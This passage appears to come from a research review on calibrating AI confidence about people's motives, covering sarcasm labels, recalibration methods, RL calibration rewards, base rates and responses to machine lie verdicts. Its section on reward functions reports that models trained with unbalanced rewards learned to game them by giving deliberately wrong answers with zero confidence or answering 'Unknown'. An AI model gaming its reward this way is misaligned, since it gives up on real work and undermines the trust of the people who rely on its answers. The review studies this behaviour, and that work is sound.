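Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels shouldn't be trusted for sarcasm. That is right if the aim is to find out what authors meant, but the same labels are good evidence of how readers take a tweet. The author labels aren't pure self-report, because a linguist rejected tweets whose explanation was unclear or unjustified. This and other quality checks left 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets people submitted. Authors also chose which tweets to submit, so the error rates may differ for ordinary tweets.

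Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected sarcasm labels from both writers and readers for 7,040 replies. Participants typed what they would say to a close friend or colleague called Steve in various imagined situations, then rated their own sarcasm. Between four and six other people rated each reply. Writers considered 31% of the replies sarcastic and readers 34%. Three small language models had F-scores 0.03 to 0.05 higher when trained and tested on the readers' labels than on the writers' labels.

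The researchers suggest that models resemble outside observers, who have no direct access to a speaker's motivation. Reader labels may also be easier to match because several people contributed to each one, which makes it less noisy than a single author's rating. Either way, developers who want a good score have a reason to choose readers as the target, even if their users want to know about authors.

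Readers also differ systematically from each other. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) compares how different groups read tweets by British women aged 25 to 34. When other British women of that age called a tweet sarcastic, its author agreed 65% of the time, compared with 46% when American men over 45 did. Both groups caught a little over 60% of the intended sarcasm, so the older men mainly saw more sarcasm that wasn't there. With links to the tweets and their authors' profiles, both groups caught more than 70%, and the agreement rates moved closer together, to 58% for the women and 50% for the men.

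Each group of authors supplied only 30 sarcastic tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain. But calibrating a model to "readers" means calibrating it to a particular panel, and the same model could look overconfident against a different panel.

### A perfect model that looks miscalibrated

Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers call each message in a set hostile, and a model gives each message a 60% probability of being hostile, matching the share of readers. If the majority label is treated as correct, every message is hostile, so the model is right 100% of the time with 60% confidence, and its expected calibration error is 0.4. To reduce the error to zero, the model would have to give every message a 100% probability of being hostile, even though 40 of the 100 readers disagree.

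Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hypothetical model that gave the exact share of votes for each label had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, which matched the votes much less well, had a lower error of 0.14.

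Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the readers on each text separately. Their strictest measure is

distance = ½ × Σ |model's probability for a label − share of readers who chose it|

With two labels, this is the gap between the probability the model gives a label and the share of readers who choose it. A model that assigns 90% to "hostile" when 60% of readers choose that label is off by 0.3.

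Their argument is convincing for calibration against a vote, but it doesn't apply to every target. If the target is the sender's report, each message has one answer, however much the readers disagree, so calibration error works normally.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can correct a finished model's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. The model first computes a raw score z for each label, and the scores become probabilities as follows:

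p(hostile) = e^(z_hostile / T) / (e^(z_hostile / T) + e^(z_harmless / T))

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect labelled messages that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For many values of T, calculate the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.
3. Keep the T with the lowest average and use it for all new messages.

If the scores are 2.2 for "hostile" and 0 for "harmless", T = 1 gives a 90% probability of hostility. T = 2 lowers it to 75%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 99%.

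Isotonic regression can make more complicated corrections. It sorts the messages by the model's confidence and compares that order with how often the model was right, or what share of readers agreed with it. This rate should never fall as confidence rises, so wherever it does, the method merges the neighbouring messages and gives them their average rate. It repeats this until the rate no longer falls anywhere.

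| Model's confidence | Readers who agree | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

When the model is 95% confident about a new message, the corrected figure is 75%. (Five messages are far too few for real use.)

Both methods depend on the labels they are fitted to. Suppose three of five readers call a message hostile. If the developer records only the majority vote, the message counts as hostile, and its contribution to the average in step 2 is −log p. That is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the message always pushes the model's confidence towards 1. If the developer records the shares instead, the contribution is

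−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is 0.67 at 0.6, 0.98 at 0.9 and 1.85 at 0.99. The minimum is at exactly 0.6.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that this pull makes temperature scaling choose too low a temperature. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the resulting error doesn't shrink, and typically grows, as readers disagree more. They propose keeping the correction methods but replacing the vote with the share of readers who chose each label. They tested this on ChaosNLI with two language models, measuring calibration error against the label of a randomly drawn reader.

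| Correction | Fitted to | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.278 | 0.360 |
| Temperature scaling | majority vote | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Temperature scaling | readers' shares | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | one random reader per text | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Isotonic regression | readers' shares | 0.027 | 0.022 |

The target a correction was fitted to mattered much more than the correction method. A far more flexible correction fitted to the vote did slightly worse than plain temperature scaling. Isotonic regression had very low calibration errors but worse Brier scores than temperature scaling fitted to the vote, so a low calibration error alone is a poor reason to choose it.

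The fourth row shows that one label per text is enough if a randomly chosen reader supplies it, which helps anyone with a small budget. Tao and colleagues also tried softening the vote by the model's average uncertainty, which needs no extra labels. This reduced the error by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, depending on the data and the model. None of their tests concerned motives. Their other tests used small photographs and images of skin disease, and the disagreement among dermatologists was simulated.

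The same methods would work with authors' reports, which also provide one label per message. But temperature scaling couldn't correct the model from the start of this section, which gives 0.8 when 30% of authors are hostile. Raising T moves 0.8 towards 0.5 but never past it, because the label with the higher score keeps the higher probability. Isotonic regression fitted to authors' reports could map 0.8 to 0.3.

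### Disagreement and doubt

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train models to state a confidence that matches the split among readers. The model gives a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In the first phase of training, texts on which readers agree count more towards learning the label, and texts on which they disagree count more towards learning to explain the ambiguity. The second phase rewards good rationales and confidence close to the readers' shares. (The next section covers the design of such rewards.)

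The table shows the average gap between the confidence of Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the readers' shares.

| Training | Sarcasm | Positive or negative emotion | Offensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Majority label only | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Label, rationale and confidence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Full method | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The full method did best, but most of the improvement over training on the majority label came simply from including rationales and confidence. Some of that improvement carried over to new tasks. After training only on emotion, the gap on sarcasm was 0.30. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "HELLOOOOO STEVE!", which three in five readers found sarcastic. The untrained model also labelled it sarcastic, with 88% confidence, and the trained model did so with 64%.

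That 64% is a good estimate of what readers think, but we can't tell from it whether the person who typed the reply was mocking Steve. All the study's targets are readers' votes, so the results can't show whether the method improves or worsens calibration to what writers meant. This would be easy to check for sarcasm, because Lu and colleagues used Jang and Frassinelli's replies, whose writers had rated their own sarcasm. Lu and colleagues compared the model only with the other raters.

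The small panels are another limitation. If 80% of all readers would call a message hostile, a panel of five has a 20% chance of splitting three to two in favour of "hostile". If only 40% would, the chance of the same split is 23%. A three-to-two split is therefore weak evidence of which kind of message the panel read, although the errors partly average out over thousands of texts.

Disagreement among readers is also different from one reader's doubt. Imagine five readers who each think there is a 60% chance that "Fine. Do what you want." is hostile. If they have to pick a label, all five will pick "hostile". Five other readers might split three to two, each of them certain. The share of votes for "hostile" is 100% in the first group and 60% in the second, so a model trained to match vote shares would learn to be certain from the first group, where every reader was unsure.

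The instructions for ChaosNLI had this effect because they told uncertain people to choose the best category anyway. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking each reader for a probability. Tao and colleagues mention an image dataset that collected such probabilities, and training on its labels gave better calibration than training on ordinary aggregated ones. Even then, an average of 60% may not match any reader's judgement. For example, half the readers may know the sender's sense of humour and say 20%, while the other half say 100%.

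### Which target suits which use

If a platform hides comments to spare its readers, its model's confidence should match the spread of judgements among the people likely to see them. Oprea and Magdy make a similar distinction in their 2019 paper. They consider the author's intention important for finding out people's opinions, and the interpretations of different audiences important for detecting hate speech. Someone who asks a chatbot how a draft will come across also needs to know how readers will interpret it, and preferably how one particular reader will.

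Suspending a user for harassment is different if the rule prohibits *trying* to hurt people, because the platform is then accusing the user of intending harm. In the example at the start of this section, a score of 0.8 could justify hiding the message, but 70% of the people who sent it would not have been trying to hurt anyone.

When a user asks what a friend meant, the model's confidence should ideally match what people in the friend's position say they meant, preferably in a survey where they have little reason to lie. The chatbot could also say how readers take such messages. "Most people would find this hostile, but most people who send it don't mean it that way" is more useful than either half alone, and it explains why the user feels hurt without blaming the friend. For this, developers need a set of messages labelled by both senders and readers. Sarcasm researchers have built sets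 like that and could do the same for hostility.

When a sender is suspected of fraud or manipulation, their denial is weak evidence, so later conduct and other evidence should count for more. But proven cases are a biased sample because they leave out manipulators who were never caught. A model calibrated to them may learn to recognise clumsy deceit and be too confident that other texts are honest.

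The majority vote is the hardest of the four to defend as a target for confidence. A moderator can use it to decide what to do with a comment, but the spread of judgements contains the same information and also shows how close the vote was.

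## Can training make a model's doubt about motives calibrated?

Developers can remap a finished model's probabilities, or they can train the model to state better ones. Much of the training that makes models good at reasoning makes their stated probabilities worse. This training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program scores each one, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

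If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I can't tell" scores zero, guessing is the best policy. Suppose a model is asked to name the motive behind "Fine. Do what you want.", and its best candidate, giving permission, has a 30% chance of being right. Naming that motive scores 0.3 points on average, which is more than it would get for "I can't tell". Confidence doesn't affect the score, so the model also loses nothing by claiming to be 99% sure.

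### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. It then earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single case. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

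If the answer has probability p of being right, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. On average, that is

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is p² − (q − p)², where p is its true chance of being right and q is the chance it states. For any given answer, the score is highest when q equals p. The score is then p², so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer. With p = 0.3, stating 0.9 scores −0.27 on average, while stating 0.3 scores 0.09.

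This works only if the two parts of the reward are balanced. A model rewarded for calibration alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows what an honest guess earns under five rewards when p = 0.3, and how accurate a small Qwen model was after training with each. The questions were about text passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

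| Reward | Honest guess earns | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.09 | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 20% | 2% |
| Minus squared error only | −0.21 | 0% | 0% |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all five rewards, so it beats an honest guess wherever the second column is negative. When the squared error counts double, it beats every honest guess with less than a 50% chance of being right. The model trained this way lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. Some models in the study ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of maths problems, so the effect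 isn't inevitable. But a model that learned to do this when judging motives would give up on the ambiguous messages, which are the ones people ask about.

If the model can phrase its answer freely, even the balanced reward favors vague answers, because they are more likely to be right. "She had mixed feelings about the plan" would get a higher reward than any specific motive. Training on motives therefore needs fixed options, or a fixed question such as whether the sender meant to be hurtful.

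Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that still peak at q = p but penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained with them tended to be less overconfident. This could make a model more cautious about accusing someone, but q is its confidence in whatever answer it gives, so the same training could also make it underconfident in "she meant no harm" and therefore too suspicious of her.

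### How much the reward helps

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They mixed those paragraphs with irrelevant ones and removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, maths and science. Calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

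| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of this kind | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar tasks worse than it was before training. Asking the model trained this way to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

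A second experiment trained the model on maths. The new reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 when only correctness was rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that errors on unfamiliar tasks remain high, and that the models can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Motives would be an unfamiliar task for a model trained on trivia or maths, so a gap of 20 points or more between its confidence and its accuracy wouldn't be surprising.

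Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, narrow the gap a little by also asking the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalising high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, against 0.20 with the reward from Damani and colleagues. But its Brier score on those tasks was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model with the same accuracy (47%) would get by stating 47% confidence in every answer. The training seems to have made the model's overall confidence suitably low without teaching it which of its answers to doubt. The newer Qwen3-8B did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.23.

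### Training the confidence words directly

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a confidence before the program can score it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, skip this step. When a model is about to complete "Confidence: __%", it has already computed a probability for every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error that each number would produce and weights it by the probability that the model writes that number:

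loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

Here q_i is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model can write only 20%, 50% or 90%, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.81, or about 0.62. Nearly all of that comes from the 90%, so training makes the model less likely to write 90% next time. Over many questions, the loss is lowest if the model always writes the available number closest to its true chance of being right. For questions it gets right 60% of the time, that number is 50%.

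ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training questions, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows calibration errors for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last two columns show averages across four sets of unfamiliar questions.

| Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
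| Qwen2.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and Qwen2.5 was still badly overconfident after training. For Llama, some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. The researchers asked it to express its uncertainty in words, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and had GPT-4o convert the wording into a percentage. The trained model's wording had an average calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model's wording and 0.11 for the trained model's numbers. This is useful for questions about motives because people usually ask them in conversation.

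### Several motives, each with a probability

A single answer with a confidence can be honest but still leave out what the user needs to know. "She was giving permission, 30%" doesn't reveal whether the other 70% is mostly harmless. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train models to list several different answers and give each one a probability. In their medical example, the model answers tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. An answer about "Fine. Do what you want." in the same format might look like this, with invented probabilities:

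1. To give permission: 0.30
2. To end the conversation: 0.25
3. To hurt the reader: 0.15

The remaining 0.30 covers motives that aren't on the list, such as joking. The reward is the number of correct motives on the list minus the average squared error of the probabilities. If the sender only wanted to end the conversation, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.56 and 0.02, and the reward is about 0.78. If the sender was joking, the reward is −0.06. The reward therefore favors listing the most likely motives and giving each one its true probability.

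On medical diagnosis, the method had a calibration error of 0.02 for the whole list, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to list answers without the confidence penalty. But the first diagnosis on its list was right 43% of the time, while a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence was right 55% of the time.

It worked badly on questions with missing evidence, which resemble sparse texts more closely. The right answer was on the list only 27% of the time, and calibration error for the list was 0.44. Puri and colleagues found that the model's probabilities tended to add up to 1, as if the list had to contain the right answer. In the example above, leaving joking off the list would then raise the probability that the sender meant to hurt from 15% to 21%. Requiring every list to include "something else" might help, though the study didn't test this.

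The method also allows several answers to be right at once, in which case the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. That suits messages sent from mixed motives, such as wanting to give permission and also to hurt a little.

### Judges that predict a split

Developers often use models as judges to decide which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A judge that only picks a winner hides how divided people are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to state the share of people who would prefer the second reply. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels. One used 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each and trained the judge to copy the share. The other used 50,000 comparisons with one label each and reinforcement learning, with the reward

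reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the labeller preferred the second reply. The table shows the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the share of labellers, followed by the calibration error.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for a probability | 0.126; 0.118 | 0.182; 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084; 0.083 | 0.117; 0.153 |
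| Ten labels per comparison | 0.097; 0.097 | 0.114; 0.134 |
| One label per comparison | 0.076; 0.088 | 0.089; 0.102 |

Training on single labels for many comparisons worked better than training on ten labels each for fewer comparisons. Temperature scaling did surprisingly well, and for Gemma it had the lowest calibration error in the table. We can infer little about people from these results, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. The researchers also tested the judges' accuracy, but not their calibration, on comparisons labelled by three people each. The Gemma judge trained on single labels agreed with the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4.

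This design would still suit motives. A sender's report of their own motive is a single label for a single message, which is the kind of data that worked best here. The model also has to answer a fixed question, so it can't gain by giving a vague or deliberately wrong answer. A developer could ask "Did the sender mean to hurt?", let y be the sender's own answer, and use the same reward.

### Finding ambiguity inside the model

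Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tried to use a model's internal signs of ambiguity. They started with about 900 pairs of sentences, each with one ambiguous sentence and one clear one. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news, while "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car" can only express a worry. More than half the pairs involved this kind of ambiguity, about what a speaker is doing with the words. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for the two sentences in each pair, then averaged across pairs to get a direction associated with ambiguity.

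They then trained the model on ordinary questions and penalised changes to its internal states that didn't lie along such directions. They called the method DART. On a set of partly ambiguous trivia questions, calibration error for Llama 3.3 70B changed as follows:

| Method | Calibration error |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.543 |
| Adding an ambiguity direction while the model answers | 0.458 |
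| Ordinary training on the questions | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions also contributed, since random directions didn't give the same benefit. These figures use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and improvements in stated confidence were generally smaller. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that the directions represent ambiguity itself.

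Making a model more sensitive to ambiguity can also create false doubt. With an ambiguity direction added, one model treated "the current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous and produced a fictitious successor, supposedly chosen in 2011.

### What carries over to motives

No published study appears to have trained a model's confidence on authors' reports of their own motives. The methods above were developed on questions with checkable answers, except for the judges of chatbot replies. Three other studies come closer to motives.

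The closest study is *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* by Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict how unfinished conversations would end, for example in a sale or a personal attack. They used proper scoring rules, and their trained 7-billion-parameter models did better than untrained open models ten times the size. In one quarrel between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, training raised a small Llama model's predicted probability of an attack from 50% to 72%. In another that also ended badly, the same training lowered it from 55% to 27%. Even GPT-4 and other large models improved on the Brier score of a constant base rate by at most 9%, so the opening of a conversation revealed little about its end. A personal attack is also conduct, not a motive, and the person who makes one may not have intended it a few messages earlier.

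In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) had models predict how unsure the speakers in a conversation were about its outcome. Their predictions explained at most 7% of the variation in the speakers' uncertainty.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games that reveal players' hidden roles at the end. Rewarding a model for winning didn't reliably make it better at these games. Rewarding it for identifying roles raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon, a game of secret teams, and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. Developers who want good judgements of motive should therefore probably reward those judgements directly, not just the success of the conversation. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' confidence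 matched how often they were right.

In Werewolf, the same training helped much more when the model had more discussion to read. It raised the model's score for identifying the werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. A sparse text is more like the first day, when even a trained model has little evidence.

### What the training data would need

The training labels would have to come from authors or from situations that reveal motives, such as games and fraud cases, because a model trained on readers' votes learns to predict how readers vote.

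Collecting enough labels is possible but expensive. Researchers have gathered 7,040 replies whose writers rated their own sarcasm, more than three times as many examples as ConfTuner needed. Hostile examples are harder to collect because hostility is rarer. If 5% of everyday messages are hostile, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 hostile ones, and getting 2,000 hostile ones would take about 40,000 messages.

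A model trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages will attribute hostility to too many people. In the earlier example, 4% of hostile senders and 1% of others wrote "Fine. Do what you want." A training set with 1,000 messages of each kind would contain this message 40 times from hostile senders and 10 times from others. The model would learn to give an 80% probability of hostility, which is perfectly calibrated on the training set. Among everyday messages, where 5% of senders are hostile, the right figure is 17%. For every 115 people who sent the message, the model's estimate would imply that 92 were hostile, when only 20 would be. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the probabilities that fit the training data.

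Developers can correct the error if they know both base rates:

correct odds = model's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose half of a model's training examples are manipulative, but only 5% of real conversations are. The model's 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/19, the odds that a real conversation is manipulative, gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. Existing datasets need even larger corrections. About 70% of the film dialogues in MentalManip count as manipulative, so a calibrated 90% on those dialogues would also fall to about 17% if only 5% of real conversations were manipulative.

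The formula assumes that hostile and harmless messages in the training set each resemble their counterparts elsewhere. This assumption often fails because researchers tend to pick harmless examples that look suspicious. Sicilia and colleagues instead fit a correction to about 250 labelled conversations from the new setting, or state the base rate in the prompt. When a motive is rare, 250 examples are too few for a precise estimate. If 5% are hostile, the sample will contain about a dozen hostile examples, and the estimated base rate could easily fall anywhere between 2% and 8%.

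The data would also need cases where "cannot tell" is the right response. Tan and colleagues leave open how to score it. A model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or make its best guess with a confidence near zero. If the program counts "cannot tell" as wrong, a guess always earns a higher balanced reward, because p² is greater than 0. If the program counts "cannot tell" as right whenever the text is ambiguous, someone has to decide which texts are ambiguous, and the model may learn to give that response too often.

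Asking for the probability of a particular motive avoids the problem. If a message gives no evidence about that motive, the model should answer with the base rate, which may be 5%, rather than 50%. To learn this, the model needs training examples in which many senders use the same words with different motives. If the only sender of "Fine. Do what you want." in the training set was angry, the model could learn that the words reliably indicate anger.

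Developers could also create such cases by deleting context, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. They could take a conversation whose author has explained the final message, and train the model on both the whole conversation and the final message alone. The author's explanation would serve as the correct answer for both, but the model would have less evidence in the shorter version. Over thousands of such pairs, the reward would favour confident probabilities when the earlier messages make the motive clear and probabilities near the base rate when only five words remain.

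## When should an AI act on a suspected motive or voice it?

The best response to a suspected motive depends on both its calibrated probability and how much harm each possible mistake would do. If there is a 17% chance that the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." meant to hurt, a chatbot could warn the user, suggest a friendly question or leave the subject alone.

Suppose the only options are to accuse the sender or to stay silent. Let p be the probability of a bad motive, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real bad motive. Accusing goes wrong if the sender is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence goes wrong if the sender is guilty, so its expected cost is p × M. Accusing costs less when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

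p > F / (F + M)

The probability above which an AI should act on a suspected motive or voice it is 0.9 if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation. A bank that suspects fraud and a friend who suspects a slight can therefore be equally confident and still be right to act differently.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model assigns 95% probability to motives but is right only 60% of the time, it will make accusations that a 90% threshold should have prevented.

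It also leaves out cheaper actions. Suppose a false accusation costs 9, a miss costs 1, and a friendly question such as "Are you sure you don't mind?" costs 0.1 and settles the matter. At a probability of 17%, the expected costs are:

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuse | 0.83 × 9 | 7.5 |
| Stay silent | 0.17 × 1 | 0.17 |
| Ask | always 0.1 | 0.1 |

Asking is the best choice here, and at every probability from 10% to about 99%. Being able to ask raises the threshold for an accusation from 90% to about 99%. Real questions are less informative because some angry people say they are fine, so the range is narrower. But an AI that can ask, wait or look at earlier messages should rarely accuse anyone over one short text.

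Telling a user there is a 17% chance that a friend is manipulating them avoids the accusation in "she is manipulating you." It also leaves the user to decide what probability is high enough to act on, since they know how much the friendship matters and what harm a mistake would do.

### False alarms at scale

A platform that screens every message will make many false accusations even with a good detector. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those and clears 90% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 manipulative messages and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

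Suppose a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a miss, and count each miss as one unit of harm. Acting on every flag would produce 990 false accusations and 10 misses, or 8,920 units of harm. Having no detector would produce 100 units. Acting on every flag does less harm than having no detector only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false accusation.

For 90% of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 0.1%. Current systems have much higher error rates. Even MentalMAD, the trained manipulation detector, wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless but often suspicious-looking dialogues.

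Human review is the usual remedy for wrong flags. If a reviewer is as accurate as the detector and makes independent mistakes, the reviewer will confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so 45% of the confirmed flags will be right. But a reviewer who reads the same few words as the detector will often make the same mistakes, so reading the earlier conversation helps more.

### How people respond when a machine accuses someone

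Human review also depends on people overruling wrong accusations. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how a machine's verdict changes people's willingness to call someone a liar. Participants wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and the researchers trained a small language model to tell them apart. The model was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but also flagging 47% of the true statements.

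Next, 2,040 other participants each judged one statement. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and they knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author money. The researchers divided these participants into four equal groups.

| Group | Made an accusation | Accusations that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 19% | 41% |
| Everyone saw the algorithm's verdict | 30% | 61% |
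| Could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |
| Could try to buy it, but never got it | 23% | 47% |

The algorithm raised the accusation rate by more than half. The increase was fine for the group who all saw its verdicts, because they also became more accurate, and people who know that half the statements are lies but accuse only 19% of the authors are too trusting.

More worryingly, 85% of the people who chose to buy a verdict accused the author when the verdict was "lie", compared with 40% of those who saw one without asking. Someone who pastes a message into a chatbot and asks whether the sender is lying resembles the buyers. If only 5% of everyday statements were lies, a "lie" verdict from this algorithm would be right about 8% of the time, so people who followed it would mostly accuse the innocent.

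Asking for a verdict may not itself make people follow it. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated the accusation rate by assuming that the 30% or so who would have bought the verdict followed it and everyone else ignored it. The result roughly matched the rate in the group that saw the verdict automatically. If so, the people who ask are the ones who already trust the machine. They don't seem to be much more accusatory by nature. Those who tried to buy a verdict and never got it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest of their group, a difference that could be chance.

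In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025, since published in *Computers in Human Behavior*), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They showed 373 people statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, each with a verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The researchers presented the verdicts as an AI's but had made them up, so that 89% were correct for one group and 54% for the other.

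Participants gave their own answers on the same 100-point scale. When the AI had called a statement a lie, their answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it had called a statement true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". The more confident the AI was in an accusation, the further their answers were from the AI's.

Part of this last result may come from how the study measured disagreement. Suppose a participant always goes halfway from the middle of the scale to the AI's answer. An accusation 10 points from the middle will leave a gap of 5 points, and one 40 points away will leave a gap of 20, even though the more confident accusation persuaded the participant more. The difference between accusations and "true" verdicts is harder to explain this way, because the AI was equally confident in both.

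Participants also did worse than the better AI would have done alone. If one statement was a lie and another was true, the AI rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants who had seen its verdicts. They were therefore wrong to reject its accusations. But no real system is known to be right 89% of the time about short texts from strangers, and the same scepticism would be sensible towards a chatbot that is barely better than chance.

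The two studies don't conflict, because they made different comparisons. von Schenk and colleagues compared people who had an algorithm with people who had none, while Loconte and colleagues showed every participant an AI's verdict. People can accuse more often than they would alone and still less often than the algorithm's verdicts would suggest. In the 2024 study, the accusation rate in the group that saw every verdict rose from 19% to 30%, though the algorithm had labelled 64% of the statements as lies. Loconte and colleagues didn't let participants choose whether to see a verdict, so their study can't show whether people who ask for one would also resist a confident accusation.

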